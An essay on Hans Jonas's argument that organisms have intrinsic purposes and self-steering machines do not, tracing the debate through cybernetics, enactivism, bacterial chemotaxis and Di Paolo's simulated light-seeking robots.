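# Hans Jonas, enactivism and whether machines can have purposes of their own

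## Jonas on living things and the target-seeking torpedo

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born philosopher who argued, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), that every living thing has purposes of its own and that a self-regulating machine has none. He wrote his doctorate under Martin Heidegger in the 1920s, left Germany before the Second World War and settled in North America in the early 1950s. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), he probably first encountered cybernetics, the new science of control and feedback, there through the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a fellow émigré in Canada.

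Enactivism is an approach to mind that treats cognition as the activity of a self-maintaining living body dealing with its surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced it under that name in 1991, drawing on Varela's earlier work on autopoiesis, the self-production of living cells. In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela added Jonas's account of purpose, beginning what Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter*, discuss as enactivism's "Jonasian turn". Jonas's account appealed because it might explain how anything can matter to a mind, since things already matter to an organism that has to keep itself alive.

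The dispute with cybernetics is about where a purpose comes from. A knife is for cutting because somebody made it or uses it for that, so its purpose is external. An intrinsic purpose arises from a system's own way of existing. Nahas traces the contrast back to Aristotle and to Immanuel Kant, who thought that organisms organize themselves so that each part is both a means and an end for the others. It is harder to decide whether a machine that steers itself has an intrinsic purpose than whether a knife does.

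### Metabolism and needful freedom

Jonas starts from metabolism, the continuous exchange of matter between an organism and its surroundings. A stone stays the same stone as long as its material holds together, but an animal stays the same animal only if it keeps breaking down its tissue and rebuilding it from new matter. As Hverven and Netland reconstruct the argument, an organism's identity therefore lies in its form, the organization of its processes, and this form must keep realizing itself in new matter.

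An engine also takes in matter and gives it off again, but Jonas replied that "food is more than fuel". *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism* (2013) explains that petrol enters the engine, burns and leaves, and the engine stays the same apart from some wear. Food, however, becomes part of the organism, including the stomach that digests later meals.

Jonas called the resulting condition "needful freedom". The organism is free of any particular matter because it can lose its current atoms and still exist, but it needs a continuing supply of new matter to do so. A stone has neither the freedom nor the need. Jonas had the idea long before the book. In March 1944, as a soldier at the front, he wrote to his wife that freedom was the guiding concept for interpreting life. He did not mean free will, which appears much later in the development of life, if at all. Di Paolo explains in his review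 of *The Phenomenon of Life* that freedom and need grow together during this development. An animal that moves can reach food at a distance, but it has to store energy for the trip and may fail on the way. It gains appetite and fear along with mobility, and Jonas doubted that the animal is better off than the plant.

Jonas attributed purpose to organisms because they exist only by continuing to do something, whereas a stone exists by inertia. In a 1968 essay that Nahas quotes, he concluded that "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal." This goal is never a finished state, because then, as Hverven and Netland point out, death would be the purpose of life. Tibaldeo and Frogneux argue that Jonas also saw more in all organic life than a tendency to preserve itself unaltered.

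In the largest step of his argument, Jonas held that an organism has a stake in what happens to it because its existence can fail. Food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. He applied to every organism the term *Sorge* (care or concern), which Heidegger had kept for human beings. The word does not imply conscious awareness; it means something closer to practical involvement. A reader can accept the earlier steps and still reject this one. A candle flame also keeps its form while its matter passes through, and it goes out when the wax runs out, yet hardly anyone would say that this matters to the flame. Hverven and Netland separate two claims. One is that an organism's activity has the organism itself as its product and end. The other is that this end is in some sense there *for* the organism, which has a point of view from which things go well or badly.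 Metabolism gives good grounds for the first claim. Di Paolo argued that it does not establish the second without an additional capacity for regulation, which is discussed with the case of the bacterium.

### Inside knowledge

To bridge that gap, Jonas appealed to experience. In his essay "Is God a Mathematician?" he imagines a god who knows the world only as matter extended in space and governed by mechanical law. This god could follow every particle into and out of an animal and explain every event, but would have no reason to regard the animal as one thing. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, quotes the passage in which, to this god, the organism is a network of physical lines that happen to converge at one place, and its apparent individuality is a fiction.

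Human beings are better placed than this god because they have, or rather are, bodies. "We happen to have inside knowledge", Jonas wrote. A hungry person knows what it is like for a body's survival to be at stake, and a list of particles leaves that out. Jonas therefore held that "life can be known only by life", which is his best-known sentence on the subject.

Jonas argued that physics gives no reason to reject this testimony, because physicists excluded purposes in advance, as a rule of method, rather than discovering that there were none. A rule about what to look for cannot settle what exists. He added that anyone who denies purposes in an argument is trying to convince somebody, which is a purpose. Hverven and Netland think a determined materialist can still call the experience an illusion, but must then concede that the denial itself was not really aimed at communicating anything.

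Both arguments apply only to human beings, so Jonas relied on Darwin to extend them to other organisms. If humans descend from other organisms by a continuous series of steps, then anyone who holds that purpose began with humans has to explain why it began there. This shifts the burden of proof but does not show that a single cell has a stake in anything, and critics who accept purposes in people regard the extension to cells as anthropomorphism. The appeal to inside knowledge is strongest in the human case, where purpose was not in dispute, and weakens with distance from humans. It weakens much faster for machines, which share neither descent nor metabolism with the person judging them.

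### The torpedo

The account of purpose that Jonas attacked came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between a present state and an intended one.

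They turned this into a definition with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) consider only an object's inputs and outputs and deliberately ignore its internal organization. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological (goal-directed in the strict sense) if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object uses signals from the goal to detect how far off it is and reduce the error.

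The definition excludes clocks, which run in an orderly way but move towards no final condition. It also excludes guns. A gun can serve a purpose, but hitting something is not part of how it works, and its owner can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets the definition because, if the ship turns, the signal changes and the torpedo turns after it. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

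The cyberneticians meant less by "intrinsic" than Jonas did. They used the word to distinguish the torpedo, which pursues its target by its own working, from a gun, which needs a gunner to aim it. Jonas used it to distinguish having a purpose from carrying one out, and he thought the torpedo, like the gun, only carried one out. He gave his reasons in a 1953 essay on cybernetics, which he reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life*. He took the question seriously, writing that if the cyberneticians were right, they had produced the first unified scheme for matter and mind since Aristotle.

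Jonas's argument begins with a human pilot steering the craft. Sachs describes the craft as a torpedo and Nahas as a ship, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Everyone agrees that the purpose belongs to the pilot, and nobody supposes that pilot and vessel form a single purposive being. Jonas then replaces the pilot with a sensor, a rudder motor and a coupling between them. The vessel moves as before, and the question is where the purpose is now.

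The purpose need not belong to the whole assembly, as a cybernetician could claim, because the assembly behaved the same way with a pilot in it, and the hull did not share the pilot's purpose then. A cybernetician could also place the purpose in the steering device that replaced the pilot. That would follow only if the pilot's purpose had consisted in the loop between eyes and hands, and Jonas denies that it did, because the pilot kept the vessel on course as a means to something else he wanted. If the pilot wanted nothing and was only obeying orders, he was indeed acting like a robot, but the commander's purpose is still unexplained, and so on up the chain of command until someone has an end of their own. Jonas calls these ends, by which people live, "ultimate concerns", and he thinks they rest in turn on every organism's concern to go on existing.

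The torpedo's activity has no such basis. It needs fuel only as a knife needs sharpening, so that somebody can use it. Switched off and stored, it is still a torpedo and will probably last longer. Its steering does nothing to renew its steel, motor or sensor. It blows itself up when everything goes right, which proves little by itself, since a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies too. Unlike the torpedo, though, the bee had been making and repairing its own body until then.

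### How well the reply holds

Rosenblueth and colleagues had left room for such an objection. They wrote that whether machines and organisms should always be studied in the same way may depend on whether one group has a qualitatively distinct characteristic that the other lacks, and that none had been found so far. They listed differences in construction: proteins against metals, ions against electrons, slow nerves against fast circuits. They did not mention that an organism produces its own parts. Jonas was in effect proposing this as the missing characteristic, which their method could not have found because it ignores internal organization.

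Rosenblueth and colleagues could say that they had only classified behaviour and that Jonas was asking about something else. His further argument is harder to answer because it concerns one of their own examples. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, may be steady at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to a machine whose feedback lacks damping, so that each correction overshoots more than the last. The movements are alike, but Jonas replied, as Nahas reports, that the patient has failed. The patient wanted to drink, and that is why the swinging counts as a disorder. In the machine, the swinging is simply what a circuit of that design does.

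Whether a feedback device is defective depends on what its users want, even if its error signal is counted as an internal standard. A torpedo ten degrees off course registers the ten degrees and acts on them. But a torpedo with two wires crossed, which steers away from every ship it detects, also has an error signal and reliably reduces the error. It is defective only because the navy wanted ships sunk; if the navy had wanted a decoy that keeps clear of ships, the same wiring would be correct. The 1943 definition comes close to implying this, since it measures the error from the final state "interpreted as the purpose", and somebody has to do the interpreting. The French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem reached the similar conclusion in the same period that only living things can be ill.

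This part of Jonas's case seems to me sound against the torpedo, and less complete as an account of organisms.

A bacterium whose regulation goes wrong dies, and this doesn't depend on a designer's wishes. But its death is a failure by its own standard only if it has a stake in living, and Jonas needed inside knowledge to establish that it does. Without that knowledge, a sceptic can describe the death as just another event, like the flame going out.

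Di Paolo has suggested that Jonas was perhaps too severe on cybernetics. Feedback is not sufficient for purpose, but it is necessary, since a creature that could not register the results of its actions could hardly pursue anything. Feedback need not guide every movement, however. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves noted that a frog strikes at a fly too fast for any signal from the fly to correct the strike. The frog still depends on feedback over longer periods, to find flies and to keep itself alive between meals. On this view, the cyberneticians mistook a necessary condition for purpose for a sufficient one.

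Sachs agrees that the loop in a guided missile cannot account for need, but he rejects Jonas's conclusion that no loop could. In an organism, structures that channel chemical processes help to produce and maintain one another, and thereby the whole system, while energy and matter flow in from outside. Sachs argues that this is a richer kind of circular causation, and that it explains needful freedom in terms biology can use. If he is right, the mathematician god overlooked something it could have calculated, and inside knowledge matters less than Jonas believed.

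Whether a machine can have purposes of its own also depends on whether every purpose must come from metabolism. In his review, Di Paolo accepts Jonas's view that a goal-seeking machine's purposes are derived and do not feed back into its constitution. But he points out that Jonas never showed how sex or caring for offspring gets its value from an organism's self-maintenance, or whether a new way of living can introduce values that outrank survival. If it can, a machine might have purposes of its own without a metabolism, and Di Paolo leaves that possibility open.

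## A bacterium swimming towards sugar: Varela, Di Paolo and Thompson

If purpose comes from self-maintenance, as Jonas held, then an organism with no brain or nerves should have it. Francisco Varela's example was a bacterium that swims towards sugar.

Many bacteria swim by rotating their flagella, thin filaments anchored in the cell's surface. When the flagella turn together, they work as a propeller and the cell swims straight. When they turn out of step, the cell tumbles at random. Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, explains how the cell steers with only these two movements. The cell senses the sugar level as it swims. While the level rises, it keeps going in the same direction. When the level falls, it tumbles until it happens to point in a better direction, then swims straight again. These bacteria can detect about fifty chemicals, including acids and heavy metals, which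 they swim away from.

So far the bacterium resembles the torpedo, and the definition that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave in 1943 would cover both. In a passage quoted in *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002), Varela wrote, "There is no food significance in sucrose except when a bacterium swims upgradient", and added that the cell's metabolism must use the molecule to keep the cell going. The sugar gradient and sucrose's capacity to cross a membrane exist whether or not a cell does, but sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism.

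Petrol is also fuel only in relation to an engine, but it does not become part of the engine the way food becomes part of an organism. Varela's account of this difference starts from autopoiesis.

### Autopoiesis

Varela developed the concept of autopoiesis with the biologist Humberto Maturana in Santiago in the early 1970s, to say what makes something alive. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. Those components continuously regenerate the network and set the system apart as a distinct unit in the space where it exists. In a bacterium, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals from drifting apart, which would stop the reactions. Sucrose supplies matter and energy for this process.

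Maturana and Varela deliberately left purpose out of the definition. They described living things as "purposeless systems" and even as machines. Thompson (2004) points out in *Life and mind* that by a machine they meant any system whose organization determines how it works, whether or not somebody built it. On this view, the cell's reactions only regenerate one another, and an observer who adds that the cell swims in order to feed is describing it from outside.

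Varela held to this view well into the 1990s. Thompson recalls asking him in June 1999 whether it was consistent with his growing interest in Jonas. Varela replied that he was "still quite suspicious" of purpose. By December he had changed his mind, writing that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology", one that belongs to life itself. He and Andreas Weber set out the new position in *Life after Kant*, which appeared the year after Varela's death and does not mention his earlier view.

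### Weber and Varela's two purposes

Kant had argued that people cannot help judging organisms to have purposes, because the human mind has no other way to make sense of a thing whose parts produce one another. He left open whether organisms really have them. Weber and Varela think it is now possible to go further, because biologists can describe how a cell produces itself, which Kant did not expect anyone to explain. Jonas had offered our inside knowledge of being alive as a reason to think the purposes are real, but he had no theory of self-organization. Weber and Varela combined his argument with the theory of autopoiesis, which explained self-organization but had no place for purpose.

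Weber and Varela conclude that a cell has intrinsic purpose of two kinds. One is to maintain its own identity, since the network's activity keeps it in existence. The other is to give its surroundings significance. To keep itself going, a cell has to take some things in and keep others out, so whatever affects it counts for or against its continuation. They distinguish the cell's environment, meaning the physical influences on it, from its world, meaning the environment as the cell evaluates it. Sucrose is a molecule in the environment and food in the bacterium's world. Varela called this evaluation sense-making.

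Weber and Varela's argument depends on the step from producing oneself to having an interest in doing so. They write that "self-production is already and inevitably a self-affirmation", but they give little argument for "inevitably". A network could regenerate itself without having an interest in the outcome, and Varela himself had once described such networks that way. Thompson tries to reconcile the two positions by suggesting that the conditions for self-production contain no purpose, but that purpose arises when an actual cell deals with its surroundings. On this view, the bacterium's purpose depends on its dealings with sugar, and autopoiesis explains less about those than Weber and Varela supposed.

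### Why more sugar is better than less

Ezequiel Di Paolo set out the difficulty in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). A network either regenerates itself or it does not, so a bacterium in a thin sugar solution is as autopoietic as one in a rich solution. The theory of autopoiesis can explain why sugar matters to the cell, because without food the network would eventually collapse, but it cannot explain why the cell prefers more sugar to less, or why it changes direction long before it starves.

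Di Paolo gives the example of a person falling off a cliff. In mid-air the person is still alive, and their cells are producing themselves as well as they did at the top. If the only standard is whether self-production continues, nothing has gone wrong until the person hits the ground. To count the fall itself as bad, we have to consider where it leads, but autopoiesis concerns only whether the organization holds now.

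Work in chemistry suggests the same conclusion. Researchers have built vesicles, tiny closed bubbles, that catalyse the production of their own membranes and can repair a rupture. Thompson notes that these vesicles are autopoietic in a minimal sense but have no internal metabolism and cannot adjust to changes around them. He had equated life with autopoiesis in 2004, but by 2011 he accepted Di Paolo's view that life requires more than autopoiesis.

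Di Paolo called the missing capacity adaptivity. By his definition, when an adaptive system is close enough to the limits of its viability, it distinguishes changes that carry it towards a limit from changes that carry it away, and responds to each kind differently. As a result, it slows or reverses the dangerous changes before it crosses the limit.

A bacterium swimming out of a sugary region meets both parts of the definition. With too little sugar it could not keep rebuilding itself, so a falling sugar level moves it towards a limit. The cell registers the fall and tumbles, whereas it would keep swimming if the level were rising. Once it hits on a better direction, the level rises and the cell moves away from the limit without having reached it. More sugar is better than less because it leaves the cell further from that limit.

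Adaptivity also allows for mistakes that are not fatal. Suppose a molecule fits the bacterium's sugar receptors but the bacterium cannot metabolize it. A cell that swims towards this molecule is following its sensors correctly, but it is making a mistake given what it needs. We can tell this without consulting a designer, whereas we would have to consult one about the torpedo whose wires were crossed.

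The same example raises a doubt, because the cell that chases a useless molecule is responding to its receptors and not to how near it is to starving. A critic could say that the cell never detects a drift towards the limits of its viability, only a chemical that usually goes with safety, and that natural selection linked the two. The standard would then come from evolution as much as from the cell. Enactivists can answer that selection explains how the cell got its receptors, while the need for sugar is the cell's own and present now. They call this condition precariousness, meaning that the cell's processes would run down if its own activity did not sustain them. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, therefore describes living as sense-making in precarious conditions, in which the need for regulation is constant. This explains how the need can be the cell's own, but the cell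 still detects threats to its viability only indirectly.

### Life–mind continuity

In *Mind in Life*, Thompson (2007) built a general account of mind on this foundation. "Where there is life there is mind", he writes. His thesis of life–mind continuity is that the organization distinctive of mind is an enriched form of the organization fundamental to life. A bacterium links what it senses to how it moves, which helps keep it alive. A nervous system greatly expands what an animal can sense and do, but on this view it extends sense-making that was already going on.

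Other philosophers had defended a continuity of organization or function. Thompson took from Jonas the further idea that some of the concepts people need to understand their own existence, chiefly needful freedom, also apply to living things in general. In his 2011 paper, Thompson also follows Jonas in tracing the beginnings of people's experience of time to metabolism, which carries the organism from what it has conserved towards what it will need next.

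The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that talk of cognition in cells confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson replied that every living thing is adapted as long as it does not disintegrate, so adaptation is a background condition of life. He uses "cognition" to mean the activity that maintains this condition, such as the bacterium's swimming. This separates the two ideas, but whether to call the activity "cognition" is still partly a choice of words. A more substantial question is whether the cell has a point of view from which sugar is good.

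Thompson at first doubted that such a cell could be conscious, and in 2007 he tentatively limited feeling to animals with nervous systems. He has since given up each of his reasons. He had argued that to be conscious of something, a creature must be able to form intentions about it, which a bacterium presumably cannot. Thompson now thinks this confuses having a feeling with recognizing it as one's own. He had also held that self-awareness requires a nervous system, but that assumes without showing that a swimming cell doesn't sense its own movement. And he had worried that if cells were conscious, the body's unconscious regulation would be hard to understand, but he had not distinguished a cell that lives alone from a cell inside an animal.

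Thompson does not conclude that bacteria feel. Moving from sense-making to feeling requires assuming that whatever responds to good and bad also feels drawn or repelled, and he finds no compelling argument for this. Responsiveness without feeling seems enough to explain the swimming. Immune systems and insect colonies may also be self-maintaining systems of the relevant kind, and few people regard them as individuals that feel.

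Anaesthetics that make people unconscious also stop single-celled organisms such as paramecia from responding to stimuli. The biologist František Baluška and the psychologist Arthur Reber think this may be a sign that these organisms feel, but anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, and the loss of response could have another cause. Thompson finds the case for limiting feeling to animals inconclusive too, because any test for feeling relies on assumptions about which creatures have it.

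This uncertainty affects Jonas's argument. Thompson asks why an organism could not have purposes and respond to its own norms but feel nothing, and he notes that Jonas does not answer. If the bacterium is such an organism, it may have a purpose of its own without sugar mattering to it in any way a hungry person would recognize. It is then hard to say what "concern" adds to adaptivity.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

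Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward argued in 2016 that the enactive account adds human qualities to the bacterium. On their reading, Jonas inferred from human concern and desire that every organism has them in some early form, and he knew that this broke science's rule against unexplained purposes. Enactivists who want to offer cognitive science a new framework would then have to give up the inference or defend a different conception of science. Villalobos and Ward prefer to return to Maturana, whose theory can describe how sucrose changes the cell's chemistry, how the cell's movement changes in turn, and whether its organization survives, without attributing concern to the cell.

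The published replies disagree about how much to concede. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* accepts the label and argues that a modern form of anthropomorphism is compatible with today's life sciences, which use many methods side by side. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that the term is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward are open to the same accusation. It matters which complaint Villalobos and Ward are making, because crediting a cell with a human trait it lacks is an error, but biologists can hardly avoid concepts that people first learned from their own lives, such as "signal" and "regulation".

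*Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* rejects the charge on the grounds that enactivism tries to justify its claims about purpose scientifically. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity supports this reply, because it mentions limits, directions of change and differences in behaviour, all of which a biologist can look for in a bacterium without drawing on her own experience of hunger. Yet Villalobos and Ward could accept every such finding and still decline to attribute concern to the bacterium. The reply is therefore a stronger defence of the claim that the cell regulates itself for its own continuation than of the claim that it cares.

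Thompson defends Jonas by denying that he was arguing by analogy. In 2004 Thompson read the appeal to inside knowledge as a claim about what makes biology possible, namely that nobody could pick out a self-producing whole among the molecules without having lived as one. He later conceded that this is not a scientific argument and cannot establish whether a bacterium's sensing feels good or bad. Even as philosophy it proves less than Jonas wanted, because we may need our own experience of being alive to recognise other organisms, but it does not follow that they have experience too.

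Enactivists could also rely less on Jonas and more on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who started from the form of an organism's behaviour. Thompson explains Merleau-Ponty's contrast between a soap bubble and a living thing. The forces acting on the bubble at that moment give it its shape, which a physical law can describe. An organism works to bring about conditions that do not yet exist, as a bacterium does when it swims to where there is more sugar. Describing the organism requires knowing the conditions in which it functions best, which are its norm.

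A torpedo also heads for a position it has not yet reached, so the comparison works only if the norm concerns the organism's own functioning. If it does, an observer can discover the bacterium's norm by watching what it does and how it fares, without ascribing hunger to the cell. This approach still requires some inside knowledge. Merleau-Ponty thought he could not understand what a living body does "except by enacting it myself".

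### Three questions for any system

The arguments about the bacterium yield three questions that apply to any system, and none of them requires knowing whether it feels anything:

- Does it produce itself?
- Can it fail by its own standard, and not only by that of a designer or user?
- Does it regulate its dealings with its surroundings by that standard?

Di Paolo reserves the word "agency" for systems that produce themselves and regulate their exchanges in this way. The bacterium clearly produces itself. It also regulates its swimming according to its metabolic needs, as far as its receptors track them. Whether it can fail by its own standard is more open to dispute, because a critic who follows Maturana can say that a starved cell has stopped existing without failing at anything. The torpedo does not produce itself, regulate its movement by needs of its own, or fail by its own standard.

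## A light-powered robot: can a machine be given needs?

The torpedo and the bacterium differ in so many ways that comparing them does not show which differences matter for purpose. The enactivist theorist Di Paolo gave some of the bacterium's features to simulated robots that look for light.

The simplest robot of this kind has two wheels and a light sensor on each side. Each sensor drives the opposite wheel, so a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel and the robot turns left, towards the lamp. If somebody swaps the sensors, the robot turns away from every lamp and runs equally well. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks what would make a robot's dealings with the world meaningful for the robot itself. Light has no meaning for this one, because nothing about the robot depends on reaching the lamp.

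The robot has a feedback loop, since its movements change what its sensors receive. Jonas had denied that such a loop is enough to give a machine purpose, and Di Paolo agreed. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, quotes Di Paolo's remark that a closed loop between sensing and moving "does not fully solve the problem of meaning in AI".

The robot also lacks agency in Di Paolo's sense, because it neither produces itself nor regulates its exchanges with its surroundings for the sake of its own viability. A leaf in the wind is not an agent either, because it does not regulate the changes in its position relative to its surroundings. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, give a living example, a sulphur bacterium that survives without oxygen in marine sediments. It copes by adjusting its internal organization, so they count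 it as adaptive but not as an agent. They count the bacterium that swims towards sugar as a minimal agent, because it acts on its relation to its surroundings.

### Scared and functionally scared

An engineer might try to make things matter to the robot by giving it emotions. Di Paolo distinguishes being scared from being functionally scared. A robot is functionally scared if it has an internal state that affects its behavior as fear would, for instance by making it retreat sooner. It is scared only if it also has something of its own to lose.

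GovTech's *Do robots experience fear?* describes a case of functional fear. Researchers used reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) to emulate a fear response in a robot's control system. In simulations, the robot assessed risks and avoided danger better than robots without the response. The response is useful, but a collision would still be bad only for whoever wanted the robot intact.

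In a related proposal, the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman held that evolution equips brains with "value systems", groups of neurons that produce a reward signal when something goes well, such as when a reaching hand nears its target. The signal then guides learning. Di Paolo and Rohde tested the idea on a simulated light-seeking robot. They used artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly varies a population of controllers and keeps the better performers. They selected for robots that approached lights and produced a signal that rose as they got closer.

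The signal was accurate, but the three neurons that produced it worked oddly. Activity in the left light sensor raised the signal and activity in the right sensor lowered it, which made sense only because of how the robot moved. It approached the lamp with the light passing in and out of the right sensor's range, and ended up circling it with only the left sensor lit.

The researchers then used the signal to train the robot, letting the connections between its sensors and wheels change in whatever way increased the signal. The robot soon performed worse. It ended up moving in a large circle that avoided the lamp, because that path produced the highest signal. The signal had indicated success only while the robot moved in its old way, and the training changed how it moved.

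The experiment does not show that every such module must fail, and Di Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that value systems have worked in robots with rigid wiring and a narrow range of behaviour. Their other argument would apply even to a module that never went wrong. If a mutation made an animal's value system mark poison as good, the poison would still kill the animal, so the value system would be wrong about what the animal needs. A robot has no needs, so its module can be wrong only about the task its designer set. Adding an emotion therefore presupposes the needs it was meant to supply.

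### Ashby's ultrastable system

Di Paolo borrowed a different approach from the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who wanted to explain how a machine could adapt to situations nobody had prepared it for. Ashby proposed the ultrastable system, which has at least one essential variable, a quantity that must stay within certain bounds, as body temperature must in a mammal. The system keeps its current parameters while the variable is within its bounds. When the variable leaves them, the system changes its parameters at random until it finds settings that hold the variable within bounds.

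An ordinary thermostat with its wires crossed heats a warm room and cools a cold one, and keeps doing so until somebody repairs it. An ultrastable thermostat would start trying other wirings once the temperature went out of bounds and stop when one worked, without having to identify what went wrong.

This ignorance is also its weakness. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, cite David Kirsh's objection that the same failure can need different remedies in different situations, so a system can't work out what to do just from knowing that it has failed. Random search can find the remedy eventually, but the number of attempts it needs rises quickly with the number of connections. If a machine has ten connections with two possible settings each, and only one combination works, a random try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. With twenty connections, the chance is about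 one in a million.

### Swapping the sensors

People eventually adapt to goggles that distort their vision. Natural selection can hardly have prepared them for this, so Di Paolo looked for a more general mechanism. In a simulation published in 2000, he gave a light-seeking robot a controller of eight artificial neurons and assigned each neuron a range of acceptable firing rates. When a neuron fired too fast or too slowly, its incoming connections changed. Artificial evolution had selected the rules for these changes, so they were less random than Ashby's. It favoured robots that approached a series of lamps and kept their neurons within range.

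Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which had never happened while the controllers were evolving. At first the robot moved away from the lamps, as the simple robot would. But this pushed its neurons' firing rates out of range, so their connections kept changing until the rates settled. In the successful cases, the robot was by then approaching lamps again. About half of the runs that had been stable over the long term recovered this way.

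The robot recovers because evolution happened to link stable firing with approaching light, so losing the light disturbs the whole network. No part of this controller produces a signal that marks light as good. Di Paolo and colleagues describe the network's tendency to preserve its own stability as a minimal case of a self-sustaining identity, and the experiment as a first step towards a model of sense-making.

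The link between stability and light is also the weak point. Froese and Ziemke observe that a network could bring its neurons back into range while the robot was still moving away from lamps, and nothing would then make it change further. Better design can make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because light helps stabilize the neurons only through the connection that evolution happened to make.

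In the simulation he published in 2010, Di Paolo gave light a more direct role by adding a battery that light recharges. Its energy level, E, follows the equation

τ dE/dt = −E + 10(S1 + S2)/2

where S1 and S2 are the readings of the two light sensors and τ, set at 2,500 time units, determines how slowly the battery responds. The level always moves towards ten times the average sensor reading. If both sensors read 1 it climbs towards 10, and in darkness it sinks towards 0.

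If a robot with a battery level of 10 loses the light completely, the level decays exponentially, following E = 10e^(−t/2500). It reaches 4 when t = 2500 ln 2.5, or about 2,290 time units, during which 23 lamps come and go. Missing one lamp lowers the charge by only about 4 per cent, so the level falls substantially only if the robot keeps missing them. Di Paolo ran the simulation over 20,000 lamps and swapped the sensors midway, which left the robot far more time to readjust than the battery took to run down.

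The battery makes the robot somewhat more like the bacterium, because a robot that settles down in the dark cannot keep its battery full, even if its neurons are stable.

### Does the robot need light?

The robot does not produce itself. The connections between its neurons change, but the neurons do not build one another, and the robot does not make or repair its wheels, sensors or battery.

The robot does regulate how it interacts with its surroundings, and in one respect more directly than the bacterium does. Its battery level is a direct measure of its energy supply, whereas the bacterium's receptors detect only chemicals around it.

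It is unclear whether the robot can fail by its own standard, because Di Paolo set the bounds and could have set others without changing what kind of thing the robot is. By contrast, nobody can decide how much sugar a bacterium needs. Froese and Ziemke make the same point about an imaginary robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. Its designers could add a rule that it must stay on the left half, but crossing the middle would then count as a failure only to them.

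An empty battery does not destroy the robot either. Froese and Ziemke say that robots in general rest without power until someone recharges them. A designer could make an empty battery fatal, for example by having the robot erase its controller when the charge runs out. This would make the robot fragile without giving it a metabolism. A starving cell falls apart because the activity that was continually building it has stopped, whereas the robot's controller would survive a loss of power if the designer hadn't programmed the robot to erase it.

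Running on real food does not settle whether a robot has needs of its own. The robot EcoBot-II was built to run on raw biomass, which living microbes on board turned into electricity. It was more precarious than a robot that plugs into a wall, because its microbes could die. But the microbes kept only themselves alive and supplied the robot with current, and Froese and Ziemke agree with its builders that it was a symbiosis of microbes and machine.

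In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) distinguish a model of something from an instance of it, and say that their own models come nowhere near being instances of autonomy. If a designer has fixed a robot's organization, the robot's goals are the designer's, however flexibly it pursues them. They still see no contradiction in building an autonomous machine, provided that the designer sets up conditions in which a system can form and maintain itself, rather than specifying the finished system.

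### Habits as a source of purpose

Such a system might not need a metabolism. Di Paolo and colleagues define value as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of a precarious process that sustains itself and thereby generates an identity. Metabolism fits this definition, but the definition does not mention it. In his 2010 paper, Di Paolo discusses whether habits also fit the definition.

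A habit keeps itself going because each performance makes the next more likely, and it weakens without practice. It can also work against the body, as in Di Paolo and colleagues' example of smoking. Metabolism may help explain the addiction, but smoking does not serve survival as breathing does. If a habit can set its own standard, then even in a living thing some purposes do not derive from staying alive. This would help fill the gap Di Paolo found in Jonas's account of values beyond survival.

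It is less clear whose standard this is. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama, 2025) compares a habit to a river that deepens its bed and so keeps flowing the same way. Nobody thinks the river has a purpose, and Barandiaran and Rama agree that a single habit is not enough for one. They say such a habit is more like a parasite than a subject.

On their view, an identity appears only when many habits depend on one another. A person who cycles to work, for instance, relies on habits of getting up early, dressing for the weather and keeping the bicycle in repair. Some of these habits also support other parts of the person's life. An action can then be good or bad for the whole web of habits, as food or poison is for a cell.

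Barandiaran and Rama add an account of goals, which they describe as constraints that shape behaviour for a time and dissolve once the agent has satisfied them. If a goal were simply the state in which behaviour ends up, nothing could ever fail. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale, finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, tries a shop, and finally gets it at a café. Each earlier attempt is a failure because the guest still wants the drink. Goals also serve other goals, as the guest wants the drink partly for the comfort and company that go with it.

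They set three minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The agent must begin an action in relation to a goal. It must be able to adjust along the way, by compensating for disturbances or trying another method. And it must end the action in a way that fits the outcome, moving on after success and either persisting or giving up after failure.

The robot in Di Paolo's sensor-swap simulation compensates for a severe disturbance, so it does reasonably well on adjustment. But the experimenter starts each approach by switching on a lamp and ends it by switching the lamp off. The robot never finishes with a lamp and turns to something else. Because it has only one task, it has no web of habits that could be damaged if it did the task badly.

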